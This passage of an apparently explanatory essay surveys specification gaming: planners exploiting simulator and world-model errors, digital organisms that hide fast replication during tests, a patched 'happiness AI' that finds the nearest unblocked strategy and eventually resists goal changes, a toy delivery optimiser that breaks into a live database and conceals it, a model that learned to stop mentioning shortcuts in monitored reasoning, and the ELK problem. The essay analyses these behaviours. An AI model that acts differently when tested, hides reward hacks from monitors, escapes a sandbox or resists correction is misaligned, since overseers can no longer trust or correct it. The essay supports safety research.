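When δ is one in a thousand, the margin is 0.09 points out of a possible 10 if *H* is 10, and 9 out of a possible 100 if *H* is 100. Planning ten times as far ahead makes the possible mistake about a hundred times as large.

The paper also proves that when policies can vary continuously, the simulator must misrank some pair of them, unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or either the simulator or reality rates them all equally. Considering only policies that are close to the best doesn't remove the problem. The theorem doesn't establish how often an optimiser will choose the worse policy in a misranked pair, and many such mistakes may be too small to matter.

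One response is to keep simulated plans short. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) found that a learned simulator was accurate enough for 200 steps, but shorter runs produced better policies. With short runs, a policy's simulated and real rewards were closely correlated, which suggests the policy was hardly exploiting the simulator.

But short plans can fail even in a perfect simulator, because they don't look far enough ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner a perfect simulator and let it look five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned simulator, the robot reached distant goals in 23% of episodes with short plans and in 30% when it replanned along the way. Predicting as far as the goal raised the success rate to 47%, even though longer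 predictions contain more error.

### From the simulator to the hardware

Muratore and his co-authors tested their account on two machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Controllers trained in a single simulator, with the manufacturer's values for the physical properties, solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the hardware in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Controllers trained across many randomised simulators worked in most cases. The researchers suspect friction in the first machine and a worn plastic gear in the second, but didn't confirm either.

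Simulated scores can also stop distinguishing good controllers from bad ones. *HANDFUL* (2026) reports nine grasping policies that succeeded 94.7% of the time on average in simulation, with little variation between them. On a real robot, their success rates varied widely and fell less for policies that made more stable contact with the object.

In other tests, simulated success rates are inaccurate but still rank the policies correctly. Every policy in *SO-101 Bench* (2026) succeeded more often in simulation than on the robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but comparisons between policies held on the robot. One policy put an object into a bin in nine out of nine simulated attempts and three out of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and therefore easier to knock out of place. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was usually 7 to 14 percentage points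 lower than real success, and the ranking again held. However, *DREAM* compared only three policies, far fewer than an optimiser would search.

### Randomised simulators and ensembles

*Domain randomisation* means training across randomised simulators. A plan that relies on one simulator's error gains little if most of the others lack that error. Muratore and his co-authors add a check for when to stop training. They train a candidate controller on one set of randomised simulators and several reference controllers on other sets. If the reference controllers do much better than the candidate in the simulators they were trained on, the candidate has fitted its own simulators too closely, and the process starts again with more simulators.

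This check takes a lot of simulation. With ten reference controllers, each trained on as many worlds as the candidate, only one-eleventh of the simulated experience trains the controller that the robot will use. Robustness can also reduce performance under normal conditions, as it did for a rival method that concentrates on the hardest worlds.

Randomisation also assumes that the real world lies within the range that the engineers chose. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a real robot hand that learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using ranges that widened automatically during training. Randomisation alone was not enough for a four-legged robot, so engineers first had to improve their model of its motors and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

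When the simulator is itself a neural network trained on recorded data, engineers can train several and look for plans that work in all of them. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) introduced such an ensemble because a single learned model "tends to make consistent mistakes", so evaluating a policy in the model used to train it reveals little. Other methods lower a plan's score where the models' predictions differ, which is likely to happen where training data are sparse. Adding models does not help if they all learned the same error, and it requires more computation. Earlier work used about five models, while *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) used 100, describing five as inadequate for long plans.

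### Planning inside learned world models

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what a robot or program will observe after each possible action. It is attractive for tasks that are hard to simulate by hand, such as folding a T-shirt. But its errors have no simple physical cause, such as a wrong mass, so engineers have trouble finding them.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens as a planner searches longer in a world model. In each round, the planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end nearest the goal, and fits a distribution to those 30, from which it draws the next 300. It normally runs 30 rounds. In a task called Wall, where the agent must go through a door into another room, the researchers ran the planner's current plan in the true environment after every round.

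The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Throughout the normal 30 rounds, the world model predicted that the plans were getting better. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that had been solved in at least one round. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and search method, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved in earlier rounds. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The failures were almost impossible to detect from the model's predictions, because the predicted outcomes of bad plans looked as realistic as those of good plans.

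The researchers traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model therefore predicted half the true movement for each action, and the search found plans with overly large actions that looked perfect because of this error. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds was 82%.

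The same study compared several remedies that leave the world model unchanged. The table shows the success rate of the final plan on Wall and on two other tasks, Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) and TwoRoom (another task with a door).

| Change to the planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Three times as many candidate plans | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| No actions outside the range in the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
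| Search stopped early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalty where five models disagree | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| Penalty where actions do not match predicted movement | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Barring actions outside the training range limits the means a planner can use, and here it did not increase the use of loopholes. The share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose fell from 52% to 37% on Wall and from 7% to 1% on TwoRoom, and stayed at 16% on Cube. But the limit also excluded useful plans, so overall success fell on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been outside the range before the limit was applied. Most of the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted, and no limit on individual actions could exclude them. The experiment provides little evidence about loopholes outside a sandbox, because this planner could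 only choose actions in the model.

The most successful remedy was a penalty in the planner's objective. A small additional network estimates the total movement command that would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the plan loses points if its commands add up to something else. This "round-trip check" added at most about 3% to planning time. Planners that had little trouble in the first place gained nothing significant from it, and in one case measured success fell from 67% to 52%. The penalty for disagreement between models helped less on Wall, probably because all five models had learned from the same faulty positions.

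Replanning hides much of the problem. The unmodified planner solved 88% of the Wall problems when each search stopped after ten rounds and the agent could make a second plan after carrying out the first. A benchmark that reported only this figure would not show how often a long search ends in a bad plan.

The same failure occurs when engineers use a world model to train a policy. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that in several training runs, robots learned movements that made no sense in reality but earned high rewards in the model, so apparent performance rose while real success fell. *WoVR* (2026) describes video models that show a robot succeeding when its actions would have failed in reality. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises generated segments that a separate model rates as badly hallucinated, so that they influence training less. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*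 (2025) instead retrains the world model on action sequences like those its planner produces, because these differ from the expert behaviour the model first learned from.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, deliberately look for errors in their world model. They train policies to earn artificially high rewards in the model, run those policies on the real robot, and retrain the model on recordings of what happens. For a humanoid robot that had to grasp and lift a box, seven rounds of this supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data. A policy trained entirely in the resulting model then did the task on the real robot.

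Exploitation is therefore manageable for some tasks, but nobody has eliminated it. More than half of the planners that Tian and colleagues tested needed repair, although all used published world models. The most direct repair requires carrying out plans that are likely to fail, which is acceptable when the worst result is a dropped box.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studied how digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, adapt to a high mutation rate. Organisms in his system ran faster, and so replicated faster, if they performed certain computing tasks. A lineage could therefore succeed by becoming faster as well as by becoming more robust to mutations, which complicated the experiment because Ofria wanted to study robustness alone.

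He therefore tried to prevent any increase in speed. After each mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to see how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population. The true goal was a population that didn't get faster, and the proxy was each mutant's speed in the test.

As Lehman and colleagues recount, replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment, unlike the population's environment, always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They appeared not to replicate in the test, so the system let them through, and they replicated quickly in the population.

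Stopping on particular inputs helped the organisms only because of the test. The system deleted every mutant that showed its extra speed in the test, so the only faster organisms left were those that didn't show it there. Without the test, fast organisms would have spread without stopping.

Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This slowed the rise in replication rates but did not stop it. Organisms evolved that randomly performed the tasks that made them run faster only some of the time. An organism that performed these tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then run fast half the time in the population.

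Realistic inputs weren't enough because an organism that performed the task only some of the time could pass the test by chance and still benefit later. If an organism performs the task with probability *p*, it passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and later benefits with probability *p*. The chance of both is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 25% when *p* = ½. Testing every mutant ten times would lower the maximum to about 3.5%, at *p* = 1/11, but not to zero.

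Ofria solved the problem by no longer relying on the separate test. Instead, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by behaving differently in the test, because Ofria was now measuring the replication rate he wanted to hold constant.

Two other stories in the collection involve restrictions. In one, researchers evolved movements for a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the commands that opened and closed the gripper, expecting the arm only to push the box. But the gripper's fingers could still move, and the search found movements that struck the box in just the right way to force them open, so that the arm could hold the box. In the other, a program that evolves repairs for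 faulty software had a limit on processor time. It produced programs that slept forever, which complied with the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

In both stories, a restriction led to an unintended solution, but it stayed inside the test. The collection also cannot show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose its 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, and a restriction that simply worked would not have been surprising.

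### The evolved radio

A test on real hardware avoids the errors of a simulator, but its boundaries are harder to control. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell provided only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. A computer generated the wiring plans, set the switches, sampled each circuit's output for two milliseconds and bred new plans from the best.

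The score rewarded a steady output close to the target frequency. It also rewarded a strong output of any kind, even noise. Layzell added the second reward because random wiring almost never oscillates, so the search needed some reward for partial progress.

Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the very high resistance of an open switch connected to them allowed the circuit to pick up faint signals.

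The scoring method and the test's lack of isolation from its surroundings both contributed to this result. A longer measurement would probably have exposed the unsteady frequency, and a shielded room would have kept the signals out. Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and a few stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their wiring and failed without it.

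Ofria's organisms exploited a coverage gap, since his test left out the variety of inputs found in the population. The radio circuits exploited a boundary that nobody had noticed, which showed that the experiment was not isolated from the room. This was not a boundary crossing, because the circuits only received signals and changed nothing outside the experiment. Selection involved no foresight or knowledge of a test in either case. It kept the programs that left the most copies and the wiring that scored highest. Behaviour can therefore differ under test even when a system cannot work out that it is being tested, as some language models can from their instructions.

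Simulating the circuits would have kept the radio signals out, because a simulation's programmer has to specify every influence on a circuit in advance. It would also have left out something that the successful circuits needed. Bird and Layzell report that the evolved oscillators did not oscillate in simulation, even when the simulation included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits.

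## An AI told to make people happy, with prohibitions added one by one

Ofria changed what he measured to stop his organisms from cheating. Designers more often keep the same measure and forbid the trick they caught. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of the *nearest unblocked strategy*, on Arbital, a group of programmers does this repeatedly.

The AI's goal is human happiness, defined by the states of human brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. This encourages the programmers to give it more computing power, and it starts finding options it had not found before.

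| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Giving people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| Researching a new happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Building a separate system to give people heroin | Any machine forcibly giving people heroin |
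| Paying humans to give people heroin | Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will, with exceptions for psychiatric hospitals |
| Running adverts that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the programmers add the last penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. It keeps getting smarter until they can no longer change its goal against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce huge amounts of natural opiates, and keep them happy by looking after their twitching bodies. None of the penalties covers this, because the opiates are made in the brain rather than taken as a drug.

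The story makes things easy for the programmers, who see every plan before the AI carries it out. The AI neither deceives them nor resists their edits until the end. The penalties fail because a brain full of opiates scores well however it gets that way, and each penalty leaves a similar route open. The AI behaves well after each patch only because it hasn't yet found that route, so a test at that point would find nothing wrong.

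The AI's plans also become less direct. The early penalties apply to what the AI does itself, so it incurs a smaller penalty by acting through a machine, then through hired people, and finally through the public. This is one way a restriction could push an optimiser towards loopholes outside its sandbox, although a thought experiment can't show how often this happens.

### When the argument applies

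The argument assumes an AI that searches for any route to its goal, and so looks for another when one is blocked. It also assumes a domain with too many routes for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer who penalises the centre square can check the other eight to be sure that none works like the centre, but nobody can check every way of changing a person's mood.

Finally, the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules define exactly what counts as a win. A weak program might still keep moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board for no good reason, and if its programmers forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left-hand edge instead.

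People do something similar when a new law bans a profitable practice. They often switch to a close variant that is still legal if they don't expect to be punished for ignoring the spirit of the law.

Arbital therefore recommends whitelisting, or allowing only categories of plan that people have approved. A whitelist for the happiness AI might include organising files and carrying rubbish. It would exclude brain alteration even if nobody had thought of it, but it would also exclude good plans that nobody had thought of.

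In a comment on the entry, a reader named Paul largely agrees with the argument but thinks people are unlikely to build a system that maximises something minus a list of ad hoc exceptions, because that "looks totally doomed". He sees the problem as an argument against designs with an explicitly written goal, and thinks an AI without one might avoid it. The reply is that alternatives, such as agents that seek a person's approval, will probably also turn out to search for a maximum once someone works out the details.

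### Rule changes in a fleet-design game

A real optimiser faced a series of patches in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used his program Eurisko to design fleets for *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a science-fiction game in which players spend a trillion credits on warships and fight each other. The fleets' designs nearly determine who wins. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes how the program designed ships, simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted the fleets and tried again. Lenat won the game's 1981 tournament.

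The simulation could be very accurate, because the same rulebook governed the simulated battles and the real ones. The program measured victory, which was exactly what Lenat wanted. The mismatch was between the rules and the kind of contest the tournament's directors wanted. For example, one otherwise awful fleet could never lose completely, because it included a tiny, unarmoured ship so agile that the enemy's larger ships could not hit it.

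*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes an exploit that led the directors to change the rules. Each fleet had to keep a minimum share of its tonnage away from the battle, in ships that served as fuel tenders. Eurisko's search led to the idea of using warships as tenders. When a front-line ship was moderately damaged, it swapped places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had only done it in desperation near the end of a battle.

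For 1982, the directors made swapping slower, but Lenat won again. According to Lenat, the revised rules created more loopholes than they removed. One let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

The new plan has a similar purpose to the old one, since swapping a damaged ship and sinking it both get it out of the way. But the happiness AI finds loopholes that the penalties failed to close, whereas a patch can also create loopholes, as the new rules did in 1982.

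Lenat did much of the searching himself. He reviewed Eurisko's results every morning, deleted ideas he thought were bad, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that Lenat was probably the real winner and used Eurisko for calculations that were tedious to do by hand. The case is therefore evidence about a person and a program searching together, and the exploits they found stayed within the game.

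### When a ban sends the plan outside

In the earlier example, barring the delivery robots from main roads was enough to make breaking into the live database the best plan. A fuller version includes a ban and a penalty. Suppose the firm scores routines out of 100 in its simulated town. Honest delivery scores 80. Scanning every parcel at the depot scores 95, and its effects stay in the simulation. Breaking into the live parcel database would score 90, but the effort required takes off 15 points, leaving 75.

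| Restrictions | Honest delivery | Depot scanning | Live database | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 95 | 75 | Depot scanning |
| Ban on depot scanning | 80 | – | 75 | Honest delivery |
| Ban, and no maps | 60 | – | 75 | Live database |
| Ban, no maps, and a charge of 20 for breaking in | 60 | – | 55 | Honest delivery |
| No maps, but no ban | 60 | 95 | 75 | Depot scanning |

With only the ban in place, honest delivery scores 5 points higher than the break-in. A further restriction backfires if it lowers honest delivery's score by over 5 points more than it lowers the break-in's score. Removing the maps lowers honest delivery's score by 20 points and doesn't change the break-in's score.

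The ban can also backfire. If the firm has removed the maps but not banned depot scanning, the optimiser scans parcels at the depot, which is useless but does no harm outside the test. If the firm then adds the ban, the optimiser goes into the live database instead. The same ban led to honest delivery when the maps were available, so its effect depends on which plan the optimiser ranks next.

The charge of 20 works only if something detects the break-in. If that happens with probability *d*, the break-in is worth 75 − 20*d* on average, so honest delivery is worth more only when *d* is above 75%. With a 50% chance of detection, the firm would need a charge of more than 30, and with a 10% chance, more than 150. False alarms also weaken the charge. If the detector catches every break-in but also flags a quarter of honest routines, both plans are worth 55.

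The optimiser may also be able to avoid the penalty by concealing the break-in. If concealment takes 5 points off the score, a concealed break-in scores 70, compared with 60 for honest delivery. However large the penalty is, it won't prevent break-ins unless concealment takes off more than 15 points.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning.

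*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the same source, in a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

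If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The comparison suggests that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more shortcuts, because it is about what the model wrote. A model can probably leave out a mention easily, so this penalty was much easier to avoid than one that detected the shortcuts themselves.

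### A thousand ways out

The delivery example had only one way out of the sandbox. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 outside plans, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of scoring higher than the best honest plan. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

If each plan has a 0.3% chance, the total is 95%.

A minor restriction could make that difference. Suppose the outside plans' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. A restriction that lowers the best honest score by 3.4 points raises each outside plan's chance of beating it from 0.1% to 0.3%. Subtracting 12 points from every outside plan's score would instead cut the overall chance from 63% to about 1%, provided the optimiser couldn't avoid the penalty.

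Blocking individual plans helps less. If the firm finds and blocks an outside plan that beats honest delivery, the chance that another one also beats it is 42% in the first case and 84% in the second. With a fixed set of plans, the firm would soon run out of loopholes to block, because honest delivery is beaten by only one plan on average in the first case and three in the second. But the happiness AI gains new options in every round, so its programmers can't catch up.

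These figures assume that the plans succeed or fail independently. If all 1,000 relied on one network connection, they might succeed or fail together, and the overall chance could be as low as 0.1%. Cutting that connection would stop them all.

### What the score leaves out

An optimiser can do harm simply because its score omits something, even if it finds no clever trick. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this for a robot working for a person who cares about several attributes of the world. More of each attribute is better, but they all draw on the same limited resources. The robot's score counts only some of the attributes, and the robot raises that score as far as it can.

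If the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts, and get a higher score.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because attention and screen space are limited. The score counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

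Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with 1 unit of each counted attribute and 7 of each omitted one. The true value is 16. As the optimiser shifts resources to the counted attributes, the true value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls back to 16, when the counted attributes are at 7 and the omitted ones at 1, and ends at about 14, when the omitted attributes reach zero. The score rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

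The final state is worse if the omitted attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if these attributes can fall far enough, optimising the score eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Their proof assumes, roughly, that extreme gains in one attribute can't keep making up for extreme losses in another.

The harm comes from scarcity, because with unlimited resources the optimiser could increase ad revenue without taking anything from the community. Limiting resources can therefore make things worse for whatever the score omits, if the demands on the optimiser stay the same. Suppose the site has to reach a score of 10. The way that uses the fewest resources is to have 5 units of each counted attribute, which takes 50 of the 100 available. That leaves room for 5 units each of diversity and well-being. With a limit of 60, there is room for only 2.2 units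 of each, and with a limit of 50 there is room for none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the person does better if the score refers to every attribute, as a penalty on the robot's overall impact does, or if the person changes the score at regular intervals, depending on how the robot has allocated resources so far. The robot in their theorem always accepts the new score. Yudkowsky's programmers also keep revising the score, but their AI keeps discovering new kinds of plan and eventually stops accepting revisions.

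### Scores that never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a score is safe to optimise by any method. They call a score *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true goal.

Suppose a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but switching to a choice of rooms with a higher score never lowers the true value.

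A score that counts every room can still rank plans wrongly if it gives the rooms the wrong weights. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, a score that counts them equally ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen (worth 3).

Randomness makes the problem much worse. In the earlier example, the owner values the rooms equally, but the score counts only the attic and the bedroom. One robot cleans only the kitchen every day. Another rolls a die each day, cleans the whole house if it rolls a six, and otherwise does nothing. The first robot scores 0 on average and the second scores 1/3. But the first is worth 1 room a day to the owner and the second only half a room, so the score is now hackable.

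Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If the robot can choose among all policies that involve chance, a score is hackable unless it ranks every policy as the true goal does or gives every policy the same value. Limiting the robot to policies that come close to the highest score doesn't help, nor does requiring it to act almost predictably. The theorem about misranking by imperfect simulators is similar.

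If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable score that distinguishes between some policies without copying the true goal's ranking. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this score is useful. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise a reward have to prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or controlling the optimisation, for example with a quantiliser or early stopping.

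Removing policies can't make a score hackable, because any misranked pair that remains was already there. In the delivery example, removing the maps led to a break-in because the firm's score was already hackable. It ranked the break-in, at 75, above honest delivery without maps, at 60, but this error had no effect while the optimiser could use maps and score 80 honestly. Removing options can't backfire in this way if the score ranks every available plan correctly, but few scores do when the range of plans is wide. A penalty, by contrast, changes the score itself, so it can create misranked pairs as well as remove them.

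The definition is also very strict, because one misranked pair of policies makes a score hackable even if no search would ever find them. For instance, a policy that solves climate change but washes no dishes would make a dishwashing score hackable, though a robot is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score does not mean that hacking will happen.

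### Learning what the patches have in common

The happiness AI takes each prohibition literally. An AI could instead treat prohibitions as evidence of what people object to. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes and breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. After the owner forbids a few more colours, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. Even the first prohibition requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise white vases in different places and lighting.

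With enough varied patches, an AI might infer restrictions that nobody has listed, even very different ones such as a ban on imprisoning small children. This may be easier than it sounds, because learning systems often favour simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of vase colours not to break.

But the simplest rule can be wrong. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may explain its rewards more simply than any rule about vases. An AI that learned this rule would have a reason to manipulate people.

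Arbital also doubts that a set of examples could cover enough cases. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the chemical boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated. The boundary between good and bad ways of making people happy is probably complicated too, so a few examples of bad ones would leave most of it undefined. This objection is weaker if the AI already has the relevant concept, because the prohibitions then only need to indicate which concept the programmers mean. The entry accepts that one instruction would be enough for an AI with a complete concept of "low-value".

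### Making loopholes unprofitable

A more optimistic reply is that constraints can work without closing every loophole, as long as the remaining ones take more effort or resources to use than they are worth. Designers and critics usually stop once the critics have found a few loopholes in a row, but each new loophole may be much harder to use than the last. To show that constraints are useless, critics would have to show that the risk stays high however many constraints the designers add.

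For example, designers could ask an AI to make at most a million paperclips within a year, for less than $10,000, without causing any deaths or shortening anyone's life by more than ten years. The AI gains nothing from taking over more factories once it has made a million paperclips. It has only a year to gather strength, and taking over the world is far harder without killing anyone.

Capping the useful score also works in the delivery example. Suppose depot scanning is still off limits, the maps are gone, and the firm ignores any points above 65. The break-in earns 65 but loses 15 points for breaking in, so it scores 50. Honest delivery still scores 60, so it comes out ahead even if the firm can't detect break-ins. This works for any cap below 75, which is the honest score plus the 15 points lost by breaking in.

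Constraints can also reinforce one another. Suppose the AI has 1,000 outside plans, each with a 0.1% chance of beating the best honest plan, and each constraint stops nine-tenths of the outside plans that would otherwise beat it. The chance that at least one outside plan beats the best honest plan falls from 63% to just under 10% after one constraint, 1% after two and 0.1% after three. But if the AI's options grow tenfold between constraints, each new constraint only cancels out the growth. Whether patching works therefore depends partly on how quickly new options appear.

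Constraints can also make an AI less useful. An AI that considers only the next minute will be poor at long-term planning, and some large tasks are hard to divide into small ones. A tight time limit can hinder honest work more than it hinders the use of a loophole, just as removing the maps did. Laboratories have measured what AI agents do when honest success is impossible. If a time limit relies on a computer's clock, an AI may also be able to get around the limit by changing the clock.

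## A vault guard whose plans are judged by predicted camera footage

The programmers of the happiness AI could read each of its plans and object. When plans are too complicated to read, people can still look at a prediction of what each plan will lead to. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines how this can go wrong, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault as its main example.

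The SmartVault protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't work out how to use them all against a clever thief, so an AI operates them in three steps:

1. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow.
2. A second model, which has learned from human ratings, rates the predicted footage.
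3. A search tries many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one with the highest rating.

The true goal is for the diamond to stay in the vault, and the proxy is the rating of the predicted footage. The prediction is the sandbox, since every plan plays out there before anything moves in the vault. The coverage gap is whatever the camera doesn't show. If a plan involves swapping the diamond for a good fake, or feeding the camera an old recording, the predicted footage still looks perfect.

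A plan that plays a recording of the untouched diamond to the camera can score higher than honest guarding. Suppose the best honest plan stops 98 out of 100 robberies, and the camera shows the other two. The recording shows an untouched diamond all 100 times, so a thorough search will select the plan that uses it.

The robot planners described earlier failed because their learned simulators made wrong predictions. The SmartVault can fail even with a perfect predictor, because a plan can produce exactly the predicted footage and still lose the diamond. In the earlier formula, U(*p*, sandbox) then equals U(*p*, world), and the whole shortfall comes from judging plans by the footage instead of by whether the diamond is safe. A better predictor may make things worse by letting the search find subtler tricks.

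The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and his co-authors think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a strong enough search would look for plans that fool every camera at once. Even a person who visits the vault is only another sensor, since a plan could include incapacitating the visitor and forging the inspection report.

Extra cameras don't hinder honest guarding, so they should make deception less common. But the deceptive plans that still work have to affect more of the world outside the vault. For example, a guard can fool one camera with a recording, but has to do something to a person to fool an inspector.

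### A reporter that answers questions

To predict what the camera will show during a theft, the predictor has to represent internally that a recording is playing. This is *latent knowledge*, information that a model uses but doesn't output. ARC proposes adding a *reporter*, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The search could then reject any plan for which the answer is no, without anyone needing to understand how the trick worked.

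The reporter is hard to train because people can't supply correct answers for plans that fool them. They start with easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that a reporter that answers honestly in these cases will stay honest when the plans become harder to follow.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The predictor may track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's model and reports which description fits. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted footage would believe, and ignores the predictor's information about the diamond itself.

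Suppose people label 1,000 clips, and a trick fools them in five. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 995, so training favours the human simulator. If people make no mistakes, both reporters match every label, so the labels can't distinguish them. The two differ only on plans that would fool a person, which the reporter is meant to catch.

ARC looks for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a case where it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, because ARC wants a method that keeps working however capable the AI becomes.

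In one round, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose there are 100 software flaws that a person could exploit, and the operator uses flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as a very thorough person would, checking all 100 flaws. This reporter passes the new training but still misses any trick that depends on ideas no person has.

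Another proposal relies on the human simulator's answers depending only on the actions and the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or change more when the predictor's internal state changes. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state only to generate random numbers. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward, but if 1% of the situations that would produce this footage involve a theft, it reports a theft 1% of the time, whether or not one has happened.

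### What training on answers can guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal impossibility result for this problem. It defines an honest AI as one that reports whatever it considers most probable, and an *evaluation simulator* as one that reports what its evaluator, either a person or an automatic check, would consider most probable.

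They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. The reward depends on matching the evaluator, mistakes included. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

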